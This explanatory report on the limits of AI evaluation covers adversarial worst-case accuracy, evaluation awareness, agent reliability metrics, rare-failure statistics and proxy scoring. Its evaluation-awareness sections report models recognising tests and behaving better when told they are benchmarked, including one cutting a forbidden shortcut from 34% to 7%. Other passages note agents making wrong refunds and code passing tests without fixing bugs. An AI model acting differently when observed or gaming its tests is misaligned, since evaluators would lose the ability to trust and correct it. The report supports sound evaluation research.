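Screening for memorised answers takes less work. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaves the suspect problems out of its headline figures. But the developer decides what counts as suspect, and the remaining problems may be easier or harder than the full set. Even when a model has not memorised the answer, the project's maintainers may reject a fix that passes the tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this when it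 asked some maintainers.

### Worst-case accuracy

Some systems, such as spam filters, face people who want them to fail. An average score is a poor guide to how reliable these systems are because attackers don't pick inputs at random. The transport formula weights accuracy on each type of case by how common that type is in use, and attackers can change those weights by choosing what to send. If a filter is right about 99.9% of messages, an attacker who finds one it gets wrong can send that message a million times.

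Engineers therefore also use *worst-case accuracy*, the share of inputs that a system gets right whatever the attacker does within stated limits. Let S(x) be the set of all allowed versions of an input x, such as every picture that differs from the original by no more than a set amount at each pixel. Let c(x′) be 1 if the system is right about version x′ and 0 if it is wrong. For n test inputs,

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min c(x′), with the minimum over all x′ in S(x)

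The minimum means that a single wrong answer among all the allowed versions makes the whole input count as a failure.

Nobody can try every version. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each one could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would already be more than 10^1465 versions. A tester tries a much smaller set of attacks, A(x). The minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set, so

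accuracy against the attacks in A ≥ worst-case accuracy

Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 pictures, leaving it with 70% accuracy. A second attack fools it on 25, including 15 of the same pictures. Against both attacks together, the classifier gets only 60 pictures right. A third attack might lower that figure or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Any fixed set of attacks, however large, therefore gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

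The history of image classifiers shows how loose that bound can be. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran a common set of attacks on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. Three of the defences for CIFAR-10 were:

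| Defence | Published accuracy under attack | Re-measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold regularisation (2020) | 71% | 1% |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 61% | 37% |
| TRADES (2019) | 56% | 53% |

The re-measured figures reverse the ranking of these three defences. A buyer who relied on the published figures would have picked the one that barely worked. The original researchers needn't have been dishonest. A defence can stop the attacks its developers tried without removing the inputs that fool the system, and the developers are badly placed to notice this. Even the 53% for TRADES is an upper bound. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the same pattern for language-model safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

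A mathematical proof can give a lower bound because it covers every allowed version of the input. But such proofs exist only for simple kinds of change, such as small differences in pixel values. They don't extend to spam, for example, because nobody can write down the set of all messages a spammer might send.

### Re-testing by independent evaluators

Evaluators test a defence better when they know how it works, can design new attacks for it, and gain nothing from a high score. Their result is still an upper bound on robustness, but usually a tighter one. The test takes weeks of skilled work, requires good access to the system, and has to be repeated whenever the system or its defences change.

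Outside testers can have limited access to new models. In September 2026 METR published an assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR could run the model for ten business days. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The same constraints would apply to a test of the model's resistance to attack.

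Timing can be a problem too. METR's November 2026 summary for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, records observations from 23 September about an early version. A short test can prove that a weakness exists, but finding nothing in ten days is much weaker evidence that attackers will find nothing when they have months to work on the released version.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

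*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

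These figures measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they raise the possibility unprompted or whether they then act differently. Models worked as agents in 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests, and some of the models' success may come from detecting this difference in format.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes its tests on the model, calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and adds that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators tried to measure unprompted awareness with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from the automated behaviour tests. According to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete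 choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

These rates depend heavily on the method. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) counted only cases in which a model's written reasoning treated the task as a test. For 11 of 15 models, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The tasks and models differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither is a general rate of test recognition.

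*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as intended) because the model appeared to recognise the test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

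### Does recognition change behaviour?

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects a choice, but not in which direction or by how much. Without that, a reader can't correct the test results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers a rough measurement. The experiment used a task on which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments, and calls the result very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the model believed about being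 tested.

The figures still illustrate why recognition matters. Suppose that a model takes shortcuts in 34% of tasks it believes are real and in 7% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises a share r of the test tasks. Then

measured rate = 7r + 34(1 − r)

If the model recognises none of the tests, the evaluator measures 34%, the same as in real use. If it recognises half of them, the evaluator measures 20.5%, and if it recognises all of them, 7%. A new version could therefore improve its score from 34% to 7% just by getting better at spotting tests, while its behaviour in real use stays the same. The change in score would then fail to predict the direction of change in real use.

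*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other research, which is divided on whether such effects are common. In one study, changing models' internal signals of being tested shifted their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied from model to model. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. A third found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. It seems well established that many models can recognise tests and that this changes what some of them do, but the effects vary too much for a deployer to correct a score by subtracting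 a typical amount.

### Unrealistic scenarios as a rival explanation

Tests of behaviour often use contrived situations, with an invented company and a convenient opportunity to misbehave. If a model acts differently there than in real work, the cause may be the odd situation itself, even if the model has not detected a test. The difference would then be an ordinary distribution shift. Li and colleagues point out that contrived scenarios can also make a score too low, because a model may misbehave when it infers that nothing real is at stake.

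Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the scenario the same and changing only the model's belief about it. They tried to do this in the experiments with internal signals and added thoughts. peralice's extra line is another attempt, since the task was equally contrived with and without it. If behaviour changes in such experiments, a lack of realism can't be the whole explanation. Comparing test scenarios with ordinary use can't separate the two explanations. The finding that 43% of transcripts show awareness also doesn't mean that 43% of the results are wrong.

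Under either explanation, contrived scenarios poorly predict how a model behaves in use. If the scenarios are simply too odd, more ordinary ones would be enough to fix this. But if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, evaluators have to build tests that it can't distinguish from real use, which will get harder as models get better at recognising tests.

### Test cases from real use

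One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, in which testers delete the last reply from a user's conversation, have the new model write its own, and examine the new reply. The user's words are authentic, so no one has to invent a scenario.

However, the rest of the conversation still comes from another model, which can affect how realistic it looks to the model being tested. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, and replacing more of the conversation, up to the last nine messages, didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, but a company releasing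 its first model doesn't have any.

Real conversations also contain private information, and few people outside the company that runs a chatbot can get them. Li and colleagues had to assemble theirs from public sources, and say the collection is unlikely to match any provider's traffic. Agents are harder still to test this way, because an evaluator can safely ask a model to rewrite a reply but not to repeat a task that deleted a customer's files or sent a payment. Those actions have to be simulated, and the model may again notice that the situation isn't real.

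## Average scores, repeated runs and rare failures

A benchmark can use realistic cases that no model has seen and still mislead a deployer, because its score is usually an average. Suppose two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund) both score 80% on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

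Now suppose that an airline picks one of the tasks at random and five customers ask for it. Agent A serves all five correctly with a probability of 80%, because everything depends on whether the task is one of its 80. For agent B the probability is 0.8⁵, or 33%. In general, if an agent solves task t with probability p_t and there are T tasks,

chance of k successes in a row on a random task = (1/T) × Σ p_t^k

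For any agent with an average of 80%, the chance of five successes in a row lies between 33% and 80%. One run of the benchmark can't show where in that range an agent falls, but a second run helps. Agent A would get the same result both times on every task, while agent B would do so on only about 68% of tasks.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this property as

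outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

A less consistent agent is sometimes more useful. If a programmer can check results automatically, agent B is the better choice, because at least one of five attempts will succeed on 99.97% of tasks, while agent A stays at 80% however often it tries. But an airline can't issue five refunds and then pick the correct one, so agent A is easier to manage there. The airline can find out which 20 tasks it fails and give them to staff.

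### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

*Consistency* includes outcome consistency and three other metrics. One compares the types of actions an agent takes from run to run, another compares the order of those actions, and the third measures how much the agent's use of resources such as time and computing varies.

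*Robustness* is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users word their requests differently scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same ratio to technical faults and to changes in the agent's environment, such as new date formats or renamed tools.

*Predictability* is about whether an agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. One metric, calibration, sorts N tasks into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

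calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check. A second metric, discrimination, detects this problem. It is the AUC for telling successes from failures, and this agent would get 0.5, the same as guessing. The third metric is based on the Brier score and combines the two:

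1 − (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence on task i and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The same agent gets 0.84.

*Safety* is about how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm could result:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts.

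The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score can hide one too. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, while one that makes minor mistakes in 8% of tasks scores 0.98 and so looks worse. This matters in practice if, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports, most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same metrics for finance but keeps them separate, and asks firms to set minimum acceptable results before testing starts. This approach is probably safer than relying on any single score.

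### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline customer. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier check found errors in the other 24.

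Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They also had a language model reword each task five ways in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. In a separate test, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agents' tool calls, with a probability of 0.2 per call. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

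Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, even at temperature zero. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

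Calibration improved in newer models, but on τ-bench most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness when tools failed or data formats changed, but rewording the task affected some much more than others. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, while several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm in a τ-bench airline task, which allows only a few valid sequences of actions, but can send the agent on a completely different search in an open-ended task.

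The high scores for technical faults are less impressive than they look. In the published procedure, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that fail for good is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Agents had to cope with a failure in about 2% of calls, not 20%. The test is weak evidence about what an agent would do if a hospital's records system went down for an afternoon.

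The finding of low consistency, by contrast, is probably understated. With only five runs, an agent can look steady by luck. If the true chance of success on a task is p, the measured consistency with K runs is on average

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

Agent B would therefore score about 0.49 in this study instead of 0.36.

The comparison between accuracy and consistency over time is harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but an agent with average accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 20% accuracy, zero at 50% and 0.81 at 95%. A model that improves from 20% to 50% can become less consistent because it now sometimes solves tasks it used to fail every time. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to repeated failure. Reliability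 may therefore lag partly because models are moving through the middle of the accuracy scale. A deployer would learn more from the chance of five successes in a row, because consistent failure doesn't raise that figure.

The study also used just one agent design per benchmark, and with 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score. The study is good evidence that an average score leaves out a lot, but the exact size of the lag is uncertain.

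### Robustness as a by-product of performance

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that once a model is very good at a task, it will be robust on that task without special effort, and that researchers could spend less time measuring robustness separately.

The study tested nine models with openly available weights on six datasets where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. It ran 100 questions from each dataset in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise (including none) and two temperatures. A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24 versions. The share of robust questions rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variation across models and datasets.

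The easiest dataset was IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Accuracy was between 95% and 97%, and between 81% and 94% of the reviews were robust. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, like agent B, it would get all 24 versions right for only 48% of reviews (0.97²⁴). These models were more like agent A, with most of their errors on a small group of difficult reviews.

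However, the 92.4% comes largely from differences between datasets, whose average accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. It is less useful for choosing between two similar models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two models from the same family were one point apart in accuracy, but one gave stable answers to 78% of the questions and the other to 56%. The pattern was similar for Recht and colleagues' image classifiers, where the overall trend was strong but was little help in comparing models with close scores. Even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of reviews got a different answer in at least one version.

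The two papers also measure robustness differently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues check whether each answer stays the same, even if it is wrong, whereas Rabanser and colleagues take the ratio of average accuracy before and after a change. Suppose that rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail. The ratio is still a perfect 1, but all 20 tasks would count as unstable under Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' stricter definition. The ratio also partly cancels out task difficulty. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found little relation between difficulty and robustness to faults or format changes, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that robustness depended mainly on how well models did at the task.

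Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The disagreement is over whether robustness needs its own tests until agents improve, and the results for the two BoolQ models suggest that it does. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied single answers to classification questions, and say that their findings may only partly apply to other kinds of task. In a task with twenty steps, for example, a small misreading at the start can affect everything that follows. A deployer can reasonably expect fewer problems with rewording where a system is almost always right, but should still test it with some local users' wordings before relying on it.

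### The rule of three

Repeated runs reveal failures that happen one time in five. A failure that happens one time in a thousand will probably not appear in a few hundred tests, and the developer may then report a failure rate of zero.

Surgeons have made the same mistake. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. They applied a rule that the statistician James Hanley had described in 1983. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

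(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*, and it works well for more than about 30 tests. Depending on the size of the series, the surgical reports were compatible with a rate of anywhere from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 operations.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still compatible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
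| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A dictation tool that gets every drug dose right in 500 test consultations could still get 6,000 wrong in a million. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of zero means little unless the developer also gives the number of tests. No failures in ten tests is compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and a published "0%" might be four failures in 1,000, rounded down.

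The 0.6% is an upper bound, so a hospital shouldn't treat 6,000 errors as the expected number. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds in later calculations can backfire. They recommend a Bayesian approach, in which analysts combine the test results with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before testing. The choice of prior matters a lot when the tests produce no failures. After 500 clean tests, a prior that makes all rates equally likely gives an expected rate of about 0.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives about 0.1%. A prior based on real information, such as the failure rates of earlier versions of the tool, would be easier to defend.

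Testing becomes impractical when the required rate is very low. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 300 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

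### Where the tests came from

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use. If all 500 tests took place in quiet rooms, a clean result doesn't give a reliable ceiling on the failure rate in noisy ones. The ceiling also becomes less reliable if the mix of cases later changes. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that the tester notices every failure. If a checker catches only half of the wrong doses, the ceiling doubles to 1.2%.

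The tester must also report every batch of tests. At a true failure rate of 0.6%, a batch of 500 has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A company that runs ten such batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures. If it publishes only that batch, readers will calculate a ceiling on the failure rate that the full data don't support. The same thing can happen innocently when engineers find a failure, make a fix that doesn't work, and start counting again from zero.

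*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to put a ceiling on the chance that the next run will fail in a new way, since developers can often fix the kinds of failure they have already seen. The method builds on an older estimate by the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. For example, if six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run produces a new kind is about 0.6%. Good's estimate is for a fixed number of runs, whereas the new ceiling holds at the chosen confidence level even if developers keep checking their results and stop when they think they have tested enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the ceiling was also lower, and so more useful, than those from simpler methods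 based on Good's estimate.

The basic version requires test cases drawn independently from real use, though Li, Hays and colleagues extend it to tests with a different mix of cases. Someone also has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind. If developers define the kinds broadly, new kinds of failure will seem rare.

### Correlated failures

Independence is often the weakest assumption. Suppose the 500 clean tests are really 100 tasks run five times each. If the system behaves like agent A, which always gets the same result on the same task, the four extra runs of each task add no information. The tester has only 100 independent results, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.6%. For a system whose results vary between runs, the ceiling is somewhere between those two figures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* makes this point about AI developers' published safety results, some of which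 come from repeated attempts at a single task.

A shared cause can have a much larger effect. Suppose a dictation tool works perfectly except on one day in 200, when a faulty update makes it write every dose incorrectly. Its average failure rate is 0.5%. If tests were independent, a tool with that rate would pass all 500 of them only 8% of the time. But a tester who runs all 500 on one randomly chosen day will see no failures 99.5% of the time. For this kind of failure, the 500 tests amount to a single observation. Spreading them over many days would help, as would monitoring the tool after release.

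Correlation also matters when harm requires several things to go wrong. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, so success is the bad outcome. Suppose the task has two steps, the agent has a 1% chance of passing each, and it gets only two attempts in total, so it must pass each step on the first try. If the attempts are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of completing the task. But if a hidden factor decides both attempts together, such as whether the target computer has an unrepaired flaw, the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. The average success rate for each step is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only those averages can't tell them apart.

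The number of attempts a clean record covers also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In another example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The record justifies that confidence for up to 185 attempts in use if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

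Deployers sometimes hope to avoid rare failures by having one model check another. If each independently misses 1% of dangerous errors, both miss the same error only 0.01% of the time. Butler and Finelli questioned this kind of calculation for software that separate teams had written to do the same job, because it assumes that the versions fail independently. That assumption is probably even less safe for language models, which often share training data and make the same mistakes, as Rabanser and colleagues note. In the worst case, the second model misses everything the first one misses, and the rate stays at 1%. A deployer can check how much the second model helps by giving it a sample of errors the first one missed and counting how many it catches.

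## Automatic scoring and the outcomes that matter

Anyone who counts failures needs a rule for what counts as one. Benchmark developers usually use a program that compares each answer with a key or runs a set of tests, because it can score thousands of answers in minutes. The program nearly always measures a proxy for the outcome that matters. Medical researchers relied on proxies long before AI researchers did, and one of their trials shows how badly a proxy can mislead.

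### The CAST trial

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but they didn't know whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had joined by March 1989. The researchers first gave them one of three drugs and used a portable monitor to check whether it suppressed their irregular beats. It did in 1,727 patients, so these patients had already succeeded on the proxy when the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo in the main trial.

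After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. *Final report CAST study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

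A simple equation shows how this can happen:

change in outcome = b × (change in proxy) + h

Here b is how much the outcome improves when the proxy improves by one unit, and h is the treatment's effect on the outcome by other routes. A proxy is a good guide if b is large and h is small. In the CAST trial, b may have been close to zero, because irregular beats could be a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death. Or b may have been positive, but h harmful enough to outweigh the benefit. If suppressing the beats saved one patient in 100 while the drugs killed six in 100 in some other way, the result would be five extra deaths per 100, about what the researchers saw. The death counts show only the net effect, so they can't separate the two explanations.

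Researchers use proxies because real outcomes are slow and expensive to measure. A monitor can show within days whether a drug suppresses irregular beats. But with 100 patients in each group, the death rates in CAST would have produced about eight deaths on the drugs and three on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 checklist that cites the arrhythmia drugs as an example, therefore asks researchers who use a proxy to comment on whether their trial is large and long enough to detect harm.

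The same two questions apply to an automatic score. Does a better score cause a better result, or do the two merely tend to occur together? What else changed when a developer raised the score?

### Code that passes its tests

The people who maintain a software project want more from a code change than passing tests, because they have to maintain the changed code afterwards. Tests look like a much better proxy than heartbeats because, if they pass, the bug is presumably gone.

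In March 2026 METR published a study of how often project maintainers would accept AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and were included as a check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and asked them to review as they normally would and either accept it or request revisions.

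The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although every one of these was already part of its project. Reviewers are inconsistent, and standards differ from person to person. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate that anyone could expect:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34% ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

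On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have satisfied a maintainer, or 33% after adjustment.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on two things. It assumes that inconsistent reviewers only ever reject good changes. If they also accept a share f of bad ones, the true share of good changes is

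(acceptance rate − f) ÷ (0.68 − f)

With f at 10%, the model in the example would get 24 ÷ 58 = 41% instead of 50%, so METR's method may overstate the models' performance. The 68% baseline is also an estimate from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't account for that uncertainty. A baseline from about 55% to 81% would fit the data, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, still large at either end.

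### Why maintainers said no

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the bug or introduced new ones, so the tests had missed errors they were meant to catch. Others fixed the bug but broke something elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were badly written, for instance with verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons maintainers rejected passing changes shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 then passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the newly passing changes fell short on code quality, so the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse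 code than the Anthropic models, by the maintainers' standards.

These differences could affect rankings. METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
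| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. Most SWE-bench problems fall within a narrow range of lengths, so these figures are heavily extrapolated, and the order in the second column could easily be wrong. METR trusts only the difference in level.

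METR is similarly cautious about the trend. The maintainers' rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. This might suggest that developers are increasingly improving test scores and not the code, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the test score. The maintainers' rate was still lower than the test score in all three projects, with gaps ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

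Some features of the study favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which could have counted against the models, since OpenAI has since found that such tests can be too strict. But in METR's own check, maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of 27 problems, and correcting for this made little difference.

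The models' biggest disadvantage was that they had only one attempt. Human contributors can revise and resubmit a change when maintainers ask for revisions, but the agents never saw the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. For a company whose engineers review an agent's work and send it back for revision, the more useful measure would be the total time needed to reach an acceptable change, which METR suggests as a future study. The 24-point gap is more relevant to a company that hopes to accept whatever passes the tests, though the models are more than a year old and newer ones may do better.

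### Care plans in two Nigerian clinics

METR could ask maintainers because they decide whether to accept a change. In medicine, it is less obvious whose judgement should count. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) compared several answers to that question using the same patients.

The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers had three-year diplomas and less training than a doctor. Each saw a patient, then wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model gave feedback on the plan, which the health worker could then revise. This produced two plans for each patient, one without AI feedback and one with it. The trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as OpenAI's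 o1-mini, which is now old.

Neither plan affected the patient's treatment. A physician at the clinic examined the patient separately, decided on the care, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not the physician had ordered them.

After receiving the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported for 95% that it helped them provide better care. Abaluck and colleagues then used four measures: the on-site physicians' ratings, the similarity between each plan and the physician's own, the laboratory results, and the ratings of academic physicians who had only read the notes. The academic physicians' ratings covered 59 patients, so the table also includes the on-site physicians' ratings for those 59.

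| Yardstick | Problem measured | Without AI | Change with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site physicians | Any error in the plan | 64.2% | −0.9 points |
| Similarity to physician's plan | Physician prescribed something the plan lacked | 65.6% | −1.4 points |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for one of three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 points |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Any error in the plan | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
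| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Any error in the plan | 93.2% | −3.6 points |

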